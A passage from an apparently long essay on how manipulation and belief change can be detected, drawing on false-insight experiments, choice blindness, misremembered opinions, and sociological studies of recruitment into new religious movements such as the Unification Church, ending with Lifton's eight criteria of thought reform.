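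The design leaves some doubt about cause. Researchers can assign people to attempt an anagram but not to have an aha moment. Participants also reported the moment after rating the claim, so someone who liked a claim might have been readier to say "aha". Laukkonen and colleagues checked for this and found similar rates of aha moments for the most and least believable claims. The comparison between groups was also uneven, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved none of the anagrams or never had an aha moment, which left 443 people with anagrams and 807 without in the first half.

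A second experiment, which recruited 1,564 people and analysed 676, addressed some of this by giving everyone anagrams. One group solved each anagram as part of the claim, as before. Another solved the word on its own with a hint, then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. Ratings averaged 6.94 in the first group and 5.98 in the second, which was about the same as the average for people who rated the claims before seeing any anagram for them. After the delay, an aha moment no longer made a detectable difference.

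Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the insight and the claim have to coincide. That may be right, but the delayed group also differed in that the word never completed the sentence. Perhaps the insight has to seem to be about the claim, and closeness in time is only one way to achieve that. The result was also less clear among correctly solved anagrams, where the test of whether the delay weakened the effect of an aha moment was not statistically significant.

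On either reading, someone who wants a claim to feel true has reason to present it just as people are discovering something. The organisers of Nadia's weekend could have done this without tricking anyone about the facts. If a talk helps her to see, correctly, that she has been angry with her former husband for years, and the next sentence is about debts from past lives, that sentence may feel truer to her because it follows a real discovery.

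### Producing a false insight

In the anagram experiments, people's insights were mostly accurate, but they wrongly took them as evidence for something else. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) produced insights that were themselves wrong.

In a trial, the participant memorises ten words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", then unscrambles four anagrams. The letters of one anagram spell "endanger", but the researchers have arranged them to look as much as possible like "gardener", which differs by a single letter. With gardening in mind, the participant types "gardener", reports whether there was an aha moment and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 10.

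In the first experiment, 150 students had false insights on 37% of the traps and on 7 to 9% of the other anagrams. Half of the students solved only 4% of the traps correctly but had false insights on 39%, so at least nine in ten of their aha moments on the traps were wrong. They had no time limit, and checking the letters one by one would have exposed the mistake, since "gardener" has two Rs and one N, unlike the anagram.

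The second experiment, with another 150 people online, varied the two factors separately. The table shows the share of trap anagrams that produced a false insight.

| | Letters arranged to look like the wrong word | Letters scrambled at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Related words first** | 24% | 12% |
| **Unrelated words first** | 7% | 9% |

Neither ingredient had much effect alone. People needed an idea already in mind and then something that looked like an instance of it. A retreat can supply both. After two days of talks about inherited burdens, a speaker asks Nadia what she has been carrying that isn't hers, and she finds an answer at once. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that an effect found with single words extends to a religion. But it describes a way to lead someone to a conclusion they will remember finding for themselves.

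On average, false insights were weaker than correct ones by 0.3 points out of 10 in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second. A difference that small would have done little to help Nadia recognise a false insight if she had no true one to compare it with.

### When there is no answer key

These results fit together if the feeling of insight signals how well an idea agrees with what a person already has in mind. Grimmer and colleagues favour a theory of this kind, called the *Eureka heuristic*. People often form ideas by processes they can't observe, and in this theory the feeling helps them pick out which ideas deserve attention before they have had time to check them.

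When an answer to a word puzzle clicks because it agrees with what the solver already knows, it is usually right. The solver knows thousands of English compounds, and very few words fit with all three of "crab", "pine" and "sauce". People also find out when they are wrong, if not in the laboratory then over years of crosswords, so they have some chance to learn how far to trust the feeling.

Worldviews lack both of these safeguards. Many incompatible accounts could explain why Nadia is tired, including night shifts, grief, an underactive thyroid and debts from past lives, and several of them might give her a feeling of insight. If the teaching would have fitted her experience equally well whether or not it was true, her insight is no evidence that it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), however reliable her insights are on crosswords. She will also never be given the correct answer to check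 her insight against.

Good scientific theories also make many facts fall into place, but this is evidence for them partly because the facts could have turned out otherwise and counted against them. People can't tell from the feeling that everything fits alone whether a theory has passed such a test or never faced one.

*The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) offers an indirect test by comparing problems that have a single right answer with open-ended ones. In the study, 100 people attempted 30 word puzzles of the "crab, pine, sauce" type and thought of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. They rated the strength of their insight after every answer. They also rated how creative each of their uses was, and two judges who did not know these ratings scored the same ideas.

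On the word puzzles, the strength of people's insights correlated fairly well with the correctness of their answers, at 0.59 on average. On the open-ended task, its correlation with the judges' scores was 0.16, slightly above the zero the researchers had predicted. An insight five points stronger on the ten-point scale went with a rise of about 1.35 points in a person's rating of their own idea, on a five-point scale, but only 0.4 points in the judges' rating.

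McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed two weeks of diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day and whether it came as an aha moment. Six months later, both groups rated the same ideas again. The writers' ratings of their aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of ideas that came without an aha moment rose slightly in both professions. This may be because physics problems more often have definite answers, which would make a physicist's sense of having solved one more reliable. But the two groups also differed in age and sex, and physicists do some open-ended work too.

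Judging whether a new use for a brick is creative differs greatly from judging whether a doctrine about past lives is true. Even so, both studies suggest that the feeling of insight becomes less reliable as answers get harder to check, while people's trust in it does not fall correspondingly. The 2026 work and Wiley and Miller's paper also replicate the finding that feelings of insight tend to accompany correct answers to puzzles. Neither paper repeats the experiment that attached insights to unrelated worldviews, so the evidence for that effect still comes mainly from one group of researchers.

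John Nash, a Nobel Prize-winning mathematician who suffered from delusions, was asked why he had believed that aliens were recruiting him. He said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". Laukkonen and colleagues quote this as an example of a normally useful signal going wrong. Nash could try to prove his mathematical ideas, and other mathematicians could check the proofs, but he had no comparable test for his ideas about aliens.

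### Insights under psychedelics

The same difficulty is greater with psychedelic drugs, because people who take them often report profound insights into the nature of reality. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann et al., 2021) surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies. On average, they had moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Some moved towards panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of all matter.

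The shifts depended partly on how impressionable people were beforehand and how emotionally in tune they felt with others during the experience. Neither factor bears on whether physicalism is true, so both look like irrelevant influences in Vavova's sense. They also make it hard to separate the drug's effect from that of the other people present.

Other studies differ on how common such changes are. *Navigating groundlessness*, a 2025 interview study, cites a survey by Davis and colleagues in which half of the atheists who had taken the drug DMT said they were no longer atheists. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* notes that Nayak and colleagues first found that a single psychedelic experience increased a range of non-physicalist beliefs, but later found little or no change in a study that followed people over time. The results may conflict because surveys taken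 afterwards attract people with dramatic stories, or because such surveys rely on people to remember what they used to believe.

*An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how such insights could go wrong, based on the laboratory work on false insights and false memories. McGuinness and colleagues summarise one such account, in which the drugs loosen people's existing assumptions, and many new ideas then arrive with great conviction but without the usual filtering for accuracy. This proposed mechanism doesn't imply that most psychedelic insights are false.

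Some insights can be checked. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019) mentions a patient in a trial of psilocybin for depression who seemed to recover a repressed memory, and suggests that therapists might accept such experiences as "psychologically real". That may be sensible in a clinic, but relatives or records might show whether the event happened. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* argues that metaphysical beliefs are more innocent than a belief in telepathy, because no experiment could refute them. By the same reasoning, no experiment could correct someone whose metaphysical insight was mistaken.

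### Explaining one's own choices

Suppose Nadia stops relying on the feeling and asks herself what changed her mind. She would have to identify the influences on her, and people can miss even quite direct ones. *Where Does Eureka Come From?* describes an experiment in which people received hints that they could not afterwards report. With a true hint, the odds that they would call a correct solution an insight were 1.87 times as high as with no hint. So outside help can make an idea feel more like a sudden discovery, provided people don't recognise it as help.

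The classic work on this subject is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers chose them, so position mattered. Shoppers cited the stockings' qualities to explain their choices, and none mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

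Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour often don't observe its cause. Instead, they pick a plausible one, using the same common-sense theories they would apply to anyone else. They described experiments in which people who had only read about the situation guessed its effects about as accurately as the participants reported them. When Nadia says the founder's arguments convinced her, she may be right. But she might say the same if lack of sleep were the main cause, because people expect to be convinced by arguments.

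Critics have reasonably objected that choosing between identical stockings is an odd case. Shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to look invented. People may know much more about decisions they have considered carefully. Experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that they have not received what they chose, partly answer this objection because participants have a real preference to report.

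In the original 2005 study, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had.

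Thomas Strandberg and colleagues applied the method to politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). Participants marked their opinions on political issues. The researchers secretly moved answers to the opposite side of the scale, then showed them to the participants. One group only had to confirm each answer, while the other also had to give arguments for it. Participants could correct an answer at any time, and in the first experiment, with 140 people, they corrected about half of the altered ones.

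The researchers then asked for the same opinions again, later in the session and a week afterwards. Both times, opinions had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had made up arguments to defend a position they had never taken. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

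Participants in this study changed their minds because they saw a false record of their own opinion and, in one group, because they then tried to justify it. None of them heard an argument from the other side. The method is manipulative by almost any account in the previous section, yet a participant who accepted an altered answer would have reported no pressure. Asking whether they could give reasons for their new opinion would not have helped either, because giving reasons was how the new opinion took hold.

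Still, participants did correct about half of the alterations, and some of the others may have involved issues they had no firm opinion on. People may also do better with the right help. In a 2013 study, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, but had a trained interviewer help some participants describe in detail how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. Introspection might therefore improve when an interviewer asks people to recall the process moment by moment instead of asking for their reasons. But those participants were describing a choice made moments earlier, while Nadia would have to go back two years.

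### Remembering the old belief

To notice that a belief has changed, people also have to remember what it was. George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested this in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973). They asked American high-school students for their opinions on social issues, including busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. Up to two weeks later, students who agreed with one another about busing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group included another student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared arguments for the opposite side.

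The arguments changed many students' positions substantially. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers as exactly as possible, and reminded them that their answers would be checked against the first questionnaire. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers accurately. Those who had changed their minds remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. Some said that the discussion had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought, but none said that it had changed their position.

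A more recent experiment found the same bias without a discussion group or an accomplice. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams first asked people whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, each person read a one-sided text that either supported or opposed their view, gave their current opinion, and tried to recall their earlier one. Those who read an opposing text changed their minds more. The more people changed, the less accurately they remembered their earlier opinion, and their errors leaned towards their current one. How well they had understood the text did not explain this.

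An invented example shows how this can distort a study that relies on recall. Before the weekend, Nadia would have given the idea of past lives a 10% chance of being true. Now she gives it 80%. If she remembers having given it 50%, a researcher who asks only afterwards will record a change of 30 points instead of 70. If she remembers having given it 80%, the researcher will conclude that the course had no effect on her belief.

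Converts often make the opposite mistake and describe their former selves as more lost than they were. Michael Conway and Michael Ross found a similar pattern in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984). Students rated their study skills and then either took a course to improve them or went on a waiting list. The course did not raise their grades, but those who took it remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made it look as though they had improved. The students on the waiting list showed no such bias.

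So people tend to remember the history they expect. They remember their views as stable if they think they merely had a discussion, but remember a transformation if they think they took a course that works. For this reason, the atheists in the DMT survey may have remembered being surer of their atheism than they were, and so exaggerated how much they changed. A movement that teaches its members to tell their story as a passage from blindness to sight leads them to strongly expect a transformation, and so does a support group for people who have left such a movement.

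Failing to notice influence is not a sign of manipulation. Wolfe and Williams's readers misremembered their earlier views after reading a text that openly argued for one side, just as Goethals and Reckman's students did after arguing with a planted accomplice. The position of the stockings influenced shoppers even though nobody had arranged the row to sell the pair on the right. If people often miss both fair and unfair influence, then "nobody changed my mind" and "I felt no pressure" are about as likely after one as after the other, which gives each a likelihood ratio near 1.

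### Recording beliefs in advance

The straightforward remedy is to record what people believe before anyone tries to influence them. This is how Goethals and Reckman could tell that their students' views had changed when the students themselves could not. A useful record would include how confident people are, since a yes-or-no answer would miss a move from 10% to 45%, as well as their reasons and what they think would change their minds. Someone who later drops a belief for a reason they listed in advance has better evidence that they responded to reasons than someone who explains the change only afterwards.

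A record of this kind shows that a belief changed, but not what changed it. To find the cause, researchers could randomly assign some people to a rested version of Nadia's weekend and others to a sleepless one. A difference between the groups would show what lack of sleep contributed, even if every participant credited the arguments for their change of mind. Studies of AI persuasion can use the same design to detect a model's influence on participants, who may not notice it themselves. As with any randomised experiment, the results apply only to groups, so they can't show what changed a particular person's mind.

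Strandberg found that people who had to argue for an opinion moved further towards it, so an interviewer who begins by asking a convert to explain the new belief may strengthen it before measuring it. It is safer to ask how confident people are before asking for their arguments, and to ask some participants only about their confidence.

Most real cases have no purpose-made record of the person's earlier views, because nobody knows to survey guests before a retreat whose organisers have hidden what it is. Old messages, diaries and letters are the best substitute, since people wrote them before they knew what would happen. Friends and relatives can help too, but they have also had time to form a theory about what happened, and their memories of the earlier Nadia may have changed to fit it.

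## Did recruits to new religious movements choose, or were they manipulated?

Records of what people believed before a conversion are rare, but some sociologists have gathered something close by watching recruitment as it happened. In the 1960s and 1970s, many young people in North America and Europe joined *new religious movements*, the term most sociologists use for recent minority religions that others call cults. Parents often thought that somebody had taken over their children's minds, while the converts usually said they had found the truth for themselves. Sociologists who attended the meetings could count how many guests joined and write down what recruits said before they had settled on an account of their conversion.

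### Three explanations of conversion

Some people see conversion as something done to a person. In the 1950s Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA publicist, claimed that communist captors could use conditioning and hypnosis to turn a prisoner into a "living puppet". Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein studied Chinese *thought reform* more carefully, and critics of cults later applied their work to recruits who had not been imprisoned. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, call the extreme version of this view an "extrinsic model" because it puts all the causes outside the convert. In this model, techniques overwhelm the will, implant false ideas and cover the real self with a false one. They object that it ignores what converts wanted beforehand. They note that even among prisoners in the Korean War, those who sincerely adopted their captors'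 ideas had been somewhat sympathetic to begin with.

Others see conversion as something a person does. Balch and Taylor (1977), in *Seekers and Saucers*, joined a UFO group whose two leaders called themselves Bo and Peep. Recruits rarely got more than a week to decide and had usually spent less than six hours with the group before joining, which left little time for conditioning. Balch and Taylor rejected the charge of mind control and argued that the recruits were already seekers, comfortable with occult and metaphysical ideas. The group later became known as Heaven's Gate, and 39 of its members died by suicide in 1997, so how people join a group is a poor guide to what will happen to them in it.

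A third view is that commitment spreads through friendship, as taste in music does. The three views are compatible, since a recruiter can lie to a seeker or befriend someone to recruit them.

### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

The best-known account of conversion through friendship comes from a study of a small West Coast group that expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, disguised the group's name, but it was the early American branch of the Unification Church. They concluded that people became fully committed members only if they met seven conditions:

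1. They felt strong and lasting tension, for example over an unhappy marriage or a frustrated ambition.
2. They looked for religious solutions rather than political or psychiatric ones.
3. They had become religious seekers because conventional churches did not satisfy them.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a business failure or the end of their studies.
5. They formed a close bond with at least one member.
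6. Their ties to people outside were weak, or became weak.
7. They spent a great deal of time with members.

Each condition reduces the number of possible converts. The last one turns people who only profess the belief into people who work for it.

By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts. Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them, and all 15 fitted the model. But Stark later regretted that they had collected far too little information about non-converts. Without it, nobody can tell how many people met most of the model's conditions but did not convert.

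The evidence about friendship is stronger, partly because Lofland and Stark observed some of it themselves. After Bertha became the first American convert, her friends Minnie Mae and Alice, who were also housewives, joined too, followed by Alice's husband and then his workmate. A graduate student called Lester turned his life over to the group's leader in America, Miss Lee, while he still doubted the doctrine. Weeks later he told an observer that he had "not entirely reconciled" the doctrine with his intellect, but that Miss Lee kept answering his questions. Lofland and Stark describe final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". If someone had interviewed Lester years later, he might have remembered being convinced before he committed himself.

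In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model's seven conditions on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and they also analysed testimonies from its newspaper. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 82% came from people recruited by friends or relatives, and only 22% came from people who had clearly been religious seekers. Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion is highly improbable without close bonds and intensive contact, but that the other conditions are not necessary. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies and singled out the same two conditions.

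Joining through friends does little to show whether a recruit was persuaded fairly or manipulated, since friends also bring people into choirs, political parties and ordinary churches. A better test would be whether the friendship depended on agreement. If members drop a guest who says no, they were probably using their affection to recruit.

### Six conversion motifs

Lofland came to think that one sequence could not describe every conversion. In *Conversion Motifs* (1981), he and Norman Skonovd distinguished six kinds.

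| Motif | What typically happens | Pressure from others | Main feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intellectual** | A person studies the ideas privately and believes before taking part. | Little or none | Illumination |
| **Mystical** | A person has a sudden vision or revelation, often alone. | Little or none | Awe, love or fear |
| **Experimental** | A person tries the practices and gradually comes to believe. | Low | Curiosity |
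| **Affectional** | A person grows fond of members, and belief follows. | Moderate | Affection |
| **Revivalist** | An excited crowd sweeps a person along. | High but brief | Love, sometimes with fear |
| **Coercive** | Others confine a person or wear them down. | High and prolonged | Fear, sometimes with love |

Intellectual and mystical conversions feel most like insight. *The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) quotes the writer Arthur Koestler on his conversion to communism in 1931. As he finished reading Lenin's *State and Revolution*, "something had clicked in my brain", and he felt that the universe had fallen into place like a jigsaw puzzle and that every question now had an answer. Koestler wrote this after leaving communism, so he could still describe the insight vividly when he no longer believed what it had seemed to reveal. A revival meeting can also produce a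 moment of revelation, but it puts the convert under far more pressure.

In *Conversion Motifs Among British Converts to Islam* (2000), Köse and Loewenthal looked for the six motifs in the life stories of 70 converts. The intellectual, experimental and affectional motifs each appeared in about 67% of the stories, so many converts must have reported more than one. The mystical motif appeared in about 14%.

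Someone who reports an intellectual conversion may still have been manipulated. If organisers hide who they are and give a well-planned series of lectures, a guest may honestly remember only that they thought about the ideas and found them convincing. Nadia, the nurse who went on the burnout course, could describe her weekend as intellectual, affectional or revivalist, and each description would be partly true.

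### Barker's count of who joined

The sociologist Eileen Barker set out to test the claim that the Unification Church used irresistible techniques. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that it took about two years to start studying the Church on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members from which to draw a random sample. She interviewed members for eight hours or more, gave questionnaires to them and to comparison groups, and lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time.

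Barker also followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% had no further involvement. About 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. Most of those who joined left of their own accord. She adds that the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter got very similar results from 104 potential recruits in the United States.

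Barker writes in *In God's Name* that the Church had almost complete control over the setting. It cut guests off from the outside world, gave them little chance to talk without a member present and often had someone accompany them to the bathroom. A review of her book *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984) also describes members showering guests with flattery. In Liverpool, someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. Barker reasons that if the setting alone determined the outcome, everyone should have joined. She concludes that the process was not irresistible, because most people did not join, or irreversible, because most of those who did later left without outside help.

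By Barker's definition, people choose when they can foresee their options and use their earlier experience, values and interests to decide between them. To apply this definition to real cases, she compared joiners with guests who did not join and with similar people who had nothing to do with the Church. The joiners were not unusually weak or suggestible. They tended to be white, middle-class and idealistic, and many were already looking for a religious answer to the world's problems.

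These differences are evidence that converts contributed something of their own. They are weaker evidence that nobody manipulated them, because a recruiter can exploit idealism as easily as weakness. On Renzo's account of manipulation, recruiters would exploit this kind of ability to respond to reasons.

### What a low joining rate can rule out

Michael Langone, a psychologist and prominent critic of cults, thought nearly 4% was remarkably high. He pointed out that only about 1% of people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves, and they then went home to their families and jobs. The Church's recruits became full-time members after a short workshop.

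The comparison has some merit, but the audiences were different. Many people at a Graham rally were already Christians, while workshop guests had agreed to give up a weekend. The rate also depends on the starting group. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than one in 200 people who ever visited one of the Church's centres were still members two years later.

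Neither figure is enough to show whether the methods were manipulative. Barker measured what share of guests joined, but a parent whose daughter has joined wants to know what share of those who joined would have done so without deception or pressure. Methods that recruit few people can still be manipulative, just as someone who sends a fraudulent email still defrauds the one reader in a thousand who believes it.

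Suppose a group hides its identity from 1,000 weekend guests, and 40 of them are members two years later. It also invites 1,000 similar people to the same weekend but tells them who is running it. If 40 of these people are members two years later, concealment probably made little difference to how many joined. If only 10 are, about 30 of the 40 members from the first group probably would not have joined without it. In both cases, 96% of the deceived guests did not become lasting members, so we can't use the low joining rate to determine whether concealment made a difference.

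Barker's result refutes the claim that the workshop would convert almost anyone. It also means that parents cannot infer from attendance alone that their child has lost the power to refuse. But many critics of cults now say they never believed that mind control works on everyone, only that it works on people who are susceptible to it.

This defence makes the idea of mind control harder to test. If critics count everyone who joins as proof that the method worked, and everyone who leaves as merely someone it failed on, no joining rate could count against the idea. To test it, they would need to say in advance which guests are vulnerable and which methods should affect them, then check whether those guests join more often when recruiters use those methods.

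### Recruitment at Boonville

The Church's most notorious recruitment took place around San Francisco, especially at a farm near Boonville. The local branch often recruited through an organisation called the Creative Community Project, whose name did not sound religious. The branch recruited David Molko, the law graduate who did not learn who his hosts were until the twelfth day.

Lofland described this style of recruitment in *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1977). Members approached young people in public places and invited them to dinner, where they found friendly company and heard a general talk about ideals. Those who seemed interested went to the farm for a weekend. Lofland called what happened there "encapsulation". Group activities filled nearly every moment, guests heard only from members and grew tired, and the lectures built up into a system that seemed logical. Members also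 surrounded guests with affection, a practice known as *love-bombing*. They then asked guests to stay a few more days, then longer, and gradually gave them work to do for the group.

Guests could leave, and many did. But concealment had at least two effects that a count of joiners would not show. It brought in people who would have turned down an open invitation from the Unification Church, and it meant that guests made friends before they learned what those friends belonged to. Lester's case suggests why that order matters, since he committed himself to the group while he still doubted its teaching. By the time recruiters told a guest the truth, leaving could mean losing several new friends as well as rejecting a doctrine.

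By Barker's definition of choice, people can choose an option only if they can foresee it. On the way to the farm, Molko could not decide whether to risk becoming a member of the Unification Church, because recruiters had concealed that this was a possible outcome. He knew by the time he formally joined, so he may have made a real choice then, although recruiters had used deception to bring him to that point. A recruit can therefore have both chosen and been manipulated.

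Barker's London figures cannot show how well the Californian method worked, because nobody randomly assigned similar guests to the two places and the Church's branches differed in how openly they recruited. Findings about the Church also may not apply to other movements. Many researchers and professionals treated its recruitment as the model for all cults, even as evidence accumulated that it was not typical.

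### The cost of leaving

Barker got to know a woman she calls Amy. In the 1970s Amy saw an advertisement for yoga classes, liked the group's combination of spirituality and charity work, took more classes and eventually moved in. "The ideology fitted my way of thinking before joining", she told Barker. Her entry does not look very coercive, though she did not know about the group's guru at first.

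Later, the group separated Amy from her family and former friends until she believed she had nowhere else to go. When she expressed doubts, members told her not to intellectualise. At a remote training centre in South America, she went short of food and sleep, suffered sexual abuse and lived in fear of punishment. She eventually took part in an attempted hijacking. An investigator who looked only at the yoga classes would have missed nearly all the important evidence.

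The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki proposed looking instead at how hard it is to leave a group. He wanted to understand why people can feel trapped in a supposedly voluntary group. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he argued that brainwashing is one of several things that can make leaving harder and so restrict free religious choice. On this view, brainwashing is mainly a way of keeping members, so a low joining rate doesn't count against the theory.

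Zablocki thought exit costs would be easy to define and possible to measure. If a member would leave for $10,000 this year but would want $100,000 next year, the cost has risen. Emotional costs are harder to express in dollars, but he thought psychologists could develop tests for them, as they have for self-esteem. According to *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, his examples of high costs included shunning, the loss of property or parental rights, and veiled threats.

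The money example also shows a weakness in the proposal, because a rising price can mean either that a group has trapped its members or that they have grown to love it. A happily married woman would demand more to leave her husband after ten years than after one, and a contented monk might likewise demand more to leave his monastery. A better measure would separate penalties the group imposes, such as ordering relatives to cut off contact, from the loss of things members value. Imposed penalties are process markers, and an investigator can often find them in a group's rules or letters without asking members whether they feel free.

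When members could lose their children or livelihood for openly doubting a belief, their continued agreement is weaker evidence that they find it convincing. But even a severe penalty for leaving does not show how the belief arose or whether it is warranted. A person may be convinced by good evidence and also know that they would lose their home if they left.

Another advantage of looking at exit costs is that they also apply to people who never joined. *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (Religion Watch, 2016) describes a study which found that people born into such groups had more trouble leaving than those who had joined. Many delayed leaving because it would mean breaking with their parents. These costs do not always keep people in, however. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort born into the Unification Church had left it.

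After Zablocki's proposal, sociologists continued to dispute whether brainwashing is a scientific concept. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) examines this conflict.

### How converts rebuild their life stories

Most studies of conversion depend on what converts say about their past. Snow and Machalek argue that conversion changes these accounts. Converts reinterpret their lives using the ideas of their new group, dropping some events and giving others a new meaning. Their stories often follow the pattern "then I thought ... now I know". Snow and Machalek do not accuse converts of lying. Everyone revises the past to some extent, but converts do so much more thoroughly because their new belief affects how they interpret everything they remember.

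In the Nichiren Shoshu testimonies that Snow and Phillips studied, converts named an average of about three problems they had had before joining, and 69% mentioned a spiritual problem such as a lack of purpose. These figures seem to give only weak support to Lofland and Stark's view that tension comes before conversion, because the study had no comparison group and surveys found similar worries to be common among Americans in general. Some converts also said they had not noticed their problems at the time. One man described his former self as "a total loser" but said that back then he had thought he was "pretty cool". He may have discovered something true about himself or learned to describe an ordinary life as a miserable one.

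Turning points raise the same difficulty. In 72% of the usable testimonies, converts mentioned an event that might count as a turning point, such as a divorce or losing a job. But when they used the term, they usually meant a moment after joining when they felt fully part of the movement. One woman chose the moment its leader waved at her during a convention.

McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives* gives another reason for caution. Every story needs a problem at the beginning, and many build towards a moment when earlier events suddenly make sense. Lofland and Stark's stages follow much the same pattern, so they may partly describe how people tell stories rather than how they convert. Storytelling could shape reports of insight too. A convert may have changed gradually over several months and later compressed the change into one evening because it makes a better story. The convert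 would not be making up the belief, but researchers who took the date and suddenness of the insight literally would be misled.

Snow and Machalek identify three other habits of converts. They explain nearly everything with one set of causes, they resist comparisons between their group and others, and they act as converts in every part of life. When a Nichiren Shoshu recruit compared the movement's recruiting to Christian evangelism, an experienced member objected that theirs was an act of mercy, whereas evangelists pressured people. Snow and Machalek present these habits as marks of conversion in general, and they had no group of fairly persuaded converts to compare with manipulated ones. Nguyen's work on clarity might make the first two habits look suspicious, but until someone makes that comparison, the habits are better evidence that a person has converted than of how it happened.

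Converts can usually say who first took them to a meeting, and other people can confirm it. They are less reliable about how unhappy they were beforehand or when they became convinced, because these memories are more open to reinterpretation. This is one reason to trust the findings about friendship more than those about inner tension.

More recent studies have the same problem. Graham-Hyde interviewed Jehovah's Witnesses, Baha'is, Pagans and Scientologists for *Empowerment & Conversion* (2024) and concluded that people join minority religions because they find them empowering. Participants said that their religion helped them make sense of the world and gave them a place to belong. This may describe well what membership came to mean to them, but people who felt empowered only after joining could easily remember that feeling as their reason for joining. Manipulative groups can also make people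 feel empowered, at least for a time.

A researcher can avoid much of this by observing recruits from the start. For *Becoming believers* (2011), a researcher joined five new members of a spiritualist group and attended all its activities for 18 months. The study describes conversion as a process of changing ideas, shaped by the group and its circumstances. Five people are too few to compare fair and manipulative recruitment, and the researcher's presence may have affected what happened. A larger study could record newcomers' beliefs and friendships every month and keep following those who lose interest, so that the accounts don't come only from people who stayed.

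## Can manipulation be identified from what a group does?

A researcher who follows recruits from their first meeting can also watch the recruiters. Psychiatrists and psychologists have drawn up lists of what manipulative groups do, so that investigators can judge a group by its conduct rather than by how its members feel. Some items on these lists, such as lying about who is running a course, are strong signs of manipulation. Others are just as common in monasteries and armies, and researchers have rarely tested the lists on such institutions.

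### Lifton's eight criteria

The best-known list comes from the psychiatrist Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. He studied the Chinese Communist programme of thought reform, which made people confess past wrongs and then re-educated them. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, he interviewed 25 Westerners, 13 of them missionaries, who had been in Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had gone through reform at universities or special "revolutionary colleges". He typically spent 15 to 20 hours with each Westerner, often starting within days of their release, and visited many of them again three or four years later. One French doctor, just released after three and a half years in prison, began by asking whether Lifton was on the side of the "people" or the "imperialists".

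Lifton drew eight themes from these interviews and offered them as criteria for judging any environment. He arrived at them by clinical interpretation rather than statistics, and he had no comparison group, such as novices in a religious order. The right-hand column of the table gives examples of what an investigator might look for.

| Criterion | Meaning | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Milieu control** | The group controls what members hear, read and say. | A ban on outside news |
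| **Mystical manipulation** | Leaders plan experiences that seem spontaneous or part of a higher purpose. | Written plans for producing a "revelation" |
| **Demand for purity** | Everything is either pure or evil, and members feel guilty for falling short. | Public shaming for small faults |
| **Cult of confession** | Members must expose their private thoughts and may confess to things they never did. | Compulsory group confession |
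| **Sacred science** | The doctrine is beyond question and supposedly has scientific precision. | A rule against doubting basic teachings |
| **Loading the language** | Stock phrases settle difficult questions. | One label for every critic |
| **Doctrine over person** | Members must reinterpret their own experience to fit the doctrine. | Leaders correcting a member's life story |
| **Dispensing of existence** | Only those who accept the doctrine have a full right to exist. | Teaching that people who leave are worthless |

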